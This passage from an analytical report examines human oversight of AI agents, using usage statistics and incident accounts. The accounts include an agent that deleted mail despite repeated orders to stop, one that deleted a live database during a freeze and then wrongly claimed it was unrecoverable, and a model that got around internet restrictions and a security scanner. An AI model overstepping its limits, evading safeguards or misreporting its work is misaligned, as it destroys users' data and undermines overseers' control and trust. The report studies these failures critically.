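Researchers who study agents will have the same trouble with unseen outcomes. If a user refuses to let an agent delete some files, the log doesn't show whether the deletion would have done harm. A company could borrow the courts' solution by assigning similar actions to different reviewers at random. It could also carry out the refused action on a copy of the files and look at the result, which no court can do. This wouldn't work for an email or a payment, because a copy can't show how the recipient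 would have reacted.

The aviation rule applies best to emergencies in which an agent or its monitor has to act before a person can respond. But collision-avoidance systems coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends, and agents built by different companies may have no such arrangement. If two agents detect a fault in a shared database and each restores a different backup, giving them priority over their users would only make their actions conflict sooner.

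## Records of deployed agents

A company that runs an AI agent can record which actions its users approve and refuse. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the users' own work is at stake. But users choose their own settings and tasks, and nobody plants a known mistake to see who catches it. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. They should be read with some caution because the company published many of them to explain why it was replacing Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check.

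### What users approve

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company infers that many of them click through by reflex.

A 97% approval rate can't establish that users are inattentive, though they may be. It means 30 refusals in every 1,000 prompts. If five of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the users might have refused all five or none of them, and the rate would be the same. Most commands in a coding session are routine, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because they approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

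Many users have also reduced the number of approval prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed practically anything, for example by letting any Python program run.

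The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw. The people most inclined to approve everything had probably turned the prompts off, so their choices are missing from the figure.

### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands.

One explanation is that people judge plans better than individual commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which users can compare with what they wanted, while the purpose of a single command may not be obvious. In a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that approval usually happens at the wrong level. Users think in terms of tasks, products ask them about individual operations, and the harm lies in the outcome. A user might approve 47 reasonable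 operations in a row without being asked whether they wanted the result.

But users could reject plans more often without paying them any more attention. Suppose a user objects to any given step 3% of the time, whether it appears in a prompt or in a plan. If the objections are independent, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a plan of 16 steps is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39.$$

Other explanations are possible. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started, and it may simply be how a user asks for a change. People who want to see a plan may also be more careful or have harder tasks. And if a user has sent back a bad plan, the commands that follow from the revised one should contain fewer mistakes to reject.

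The 39% also doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans, because a user may reject a safe plan that they find clumsy. To compare the two levels fairly, researchers would have to put the same harmful mistake into a plan for some users and into a single command for others. The existing figures make it reasonable to ask about plans, particularly when a request is ambiguous, but they don't show that approving a plan makes later checks unnecessary.

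### Asking and interrupting

The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, and the user can interrupt without being asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often each happened in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

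The table gives the most common reasons the agent stopped.

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The largest group is what this report calls human tie-breaks, which the agent offers about three times as often as it stops for approval. (The 11% covers only the agent's own decisions to stop, not the prompts that the product generates automatically.) Tie-breaks are therefore already routine in at least one widely used product, though experiments on human deciders have mostly tested approval.

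These figures don't show that the agent asks at the right times. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as planning mode may affect the pattern. The records also don't measure how good the users' answers were.

Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions). In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked first. The same mistake would not appear among the interruptions if no user was watching. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

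People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble.

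This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Interrupting also protects users only if they can react before the damage is done. A user who sees an agent making a mistake on a long programming task can usually correct it, but a single command can delete a database before anyone has read the command.

Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude estimated that 73% of them had some human involvement, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that reliably recognised these actions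 could ask a person about each one and still proceed without asking more than 99% of the time.

### Serious harm under each kind of review

Anthropic compared the results of human approval with those of the automated check in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

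Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. The manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The gap is in the same direction as the tester experiment's result, and this time the harm was real. But the comparison can't establish how much of the gap the check caused.

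Users chose which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves the automated mode whenever he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more opportunities for level 7 harm, and would show more of it than automated sessions even if people and the check were equally good at stopping it.

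What gets through under manual approval also depends on the user's standing rules, not just their attention. A standing rule can let a harmful command through without a prompt, so the user may never get a chance to refuse it. Claude Code's automated mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so people who keep manual approval might get some of the same benefit by deleting their broad rules.

The percentages also count only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and automated sessions at different rates. Suppose they flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones. The published percentages would then correspond to about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful automated ones. The order reverses whenever automated sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They might be flagged more often because they run longer, although a longer session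 also gets more work done for the same amount of harm.

Finally, the grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which is the judgment the automated check most often got wrong. If the grading model also wrongly infers consent, it will fail to count some of the harm that the check let through and make the check look better than it is. A sample graded by people who don't know which mode each session used would help settle this.

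### What users keep for themselves

The people Vorwerck interviewed did not rely on the check for every decision. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses the automated mode for all his programming but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner Health set the check not to approve messages to other people. Before Anthropic released the check, the Nuro engineer had built a similar system, in which a small model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person.

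Anthropic selected these satisfied customers, so their accounts are weak evidence of how well the check works. But their exceptions are sensible. A message can't be unsent, its recipient hasn't agreed to deal with an agent, and the user can judge the relationship better than the check can. The reason is different for live infrastructure, where the user keeps the decision mainly because a mistake would do so much damage. Whether keeping these decisions makes the work safer depends on whether users continue to read the approval prompts.

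Most people will probably never adjust these settings. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic said it would make the automated check the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People will therefore make fewer decisions, and those decisions will tend to be about actions the check flagged as suspicious.

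### The agent that emptied a mailbox

Individual incidents can't show how often agents fail, because people publicise the failures. They do show in which order things went wrong.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's accounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to." The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox.

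On the real mailbox, the agent announced that it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue told it not to. It went ahead, and further orders to stop that she sent from her phone had no effect, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. She then ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes. By then, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the case more cautiously, as a report that the agent had tried to delete her mail.

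Yue blames the size of her mailbox. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent approaches the limit, it replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes the summary omitted her instruction, leaving the agent with the task but not the restriction. The test mailbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there were no evidence that the instruction would survive it.

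Other causes remain possible. OpenClaw also reads standing instructions from files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it remembered her rule and had violated it, but this is weak evidence against her explanation because her question had just restated the rule.

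The second of the five conditions for a useful human decision was the first to fail, because the agent didn't ask before acting. If its announcement counts as asking, the third failed instead, because the agent didn't wait for an answer. Yue then answered clearly and correctly, so the fourth held. The fifth failed because the agent carried on despite that answer.

The two failures call for different remedies. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a rule stored in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction, while one given only in conversation was likely to be lost. Storing the rule there might have made the agent ask, but a model can still ignore a rule in its context. Stopping an agent that is already acting requires a control that doesn't depend on the model. OpenClaw reportedly has a built-in command, the single word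 "stop", but Yue had phrased her orders differently. Shutting down the processes worked because the model had no part in it, which is the reasoning behind Carey's simple, separate shutdown module.

### The agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent from the programming company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) reports that it had a directive to show him every proposed change first. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

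The second condition failed again. Lemkin's instructions were clear, and the agent did not consult him. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after getting empty results. Many news reports repeated this, but a language model's later account of its own actions isn't a reliable guide to what caused them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it unacceptable.

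Lemkin then had to decide whether to try to recover the data. The agent told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but it was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a feature for restoring the database. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he would have given up on recoverable data. The fourth condition was in danger here because he depended on the agent for the facts he needed to answer well. Lemkin told Nolan that he should have challenged the agent's claims about the database.

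Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools, and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most valuable of these against this kind of accident, because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing a problem, asking about it or obeying, or on the user reading anything.

The public learned of both incidents mainly from one person's posts and screenshots. The companies' records could show exactly what information the agents had when they acted, which the screenshots can't.

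### Two instructions and a public posting

Developers have also described failures by agents they use internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model found an improvement, got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted the result publicly.

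A priority order should easily settle this conflict between objectives, since the people who assigned the task had said "only". The model followed the less authoritative instruction without asking about the contradiction, so the second condition failed here too. Earlier models had run into the same restrictions and given up on the public submission. They may have been no better at ranking the two instructions, since giving up would have prevented the harm either way.

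OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries credited it. Nothing dangerous leaked, but if an agent published a client's files, that would be just as impossible to undo.

In a similar case that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. But the automated check refused and asked the user what to do next. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control over the cloud account before the check stopped it. Anthropic picked these examples to show its check working, so they don't indicate how often it fails. They do show that a separate reviewer can bring a decision to a person when the agent has neither noticed the problem nor asked.

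OpenAI's second example is harder to catch by reviewing one action at a time. While working on a problem, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it got past the scanner through steps that might each have looked acceptable. It told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner. That is better than concealment, but it doesn't let the user decide whether the model should proceed, and in a session that lasts for days they may not read the comment until much later.

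OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. If the monitor detects that the model is bypassing a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can examine what happened and decide whether to continue. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, a weakness Yue suspected in OpenClaw. It trained the new model to remember them better.

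When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on a shared system, but the command timed out and had no effect. The rating may be fair for that outcome, but the same attempt could do more damage if the command did not time out. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

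### A model that didn't ask often enough to release

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did too much without asking. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model would proceed with a task without the user's permission and sometimes use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

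Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding what the company calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within its authority. OpenAI has published no figures for either behavior, and one model isn't enough to show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The *AgentAbstain* results suggest that developers may be able to improve one without making the other worse.

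The decline in honesty makes the other problem worse. A user who can't rely on an agent to ask first has to rely on its reports, and if a report is inaccurate, the user may not know there is anything to reverse. Inaccurate reports also weaken any study that uses the agent's own account as a record of events.

People can be slow to decide even when a warning reaches them quickly. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the company took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the training run. The delay did no reported harm, but it would have been far too long in Yue's case, where the agent went through hundreds of messages before she reached her computer.

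The public record of such incidents is also incomplete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 25 September that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing them, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI is still reviewing how its agents used the internet during training and testing, and is publishing summaries during the review. The number of known incidents will therefore probably rise even if agents behave no worse, so it is a poor measure of whether human oversight is improving.
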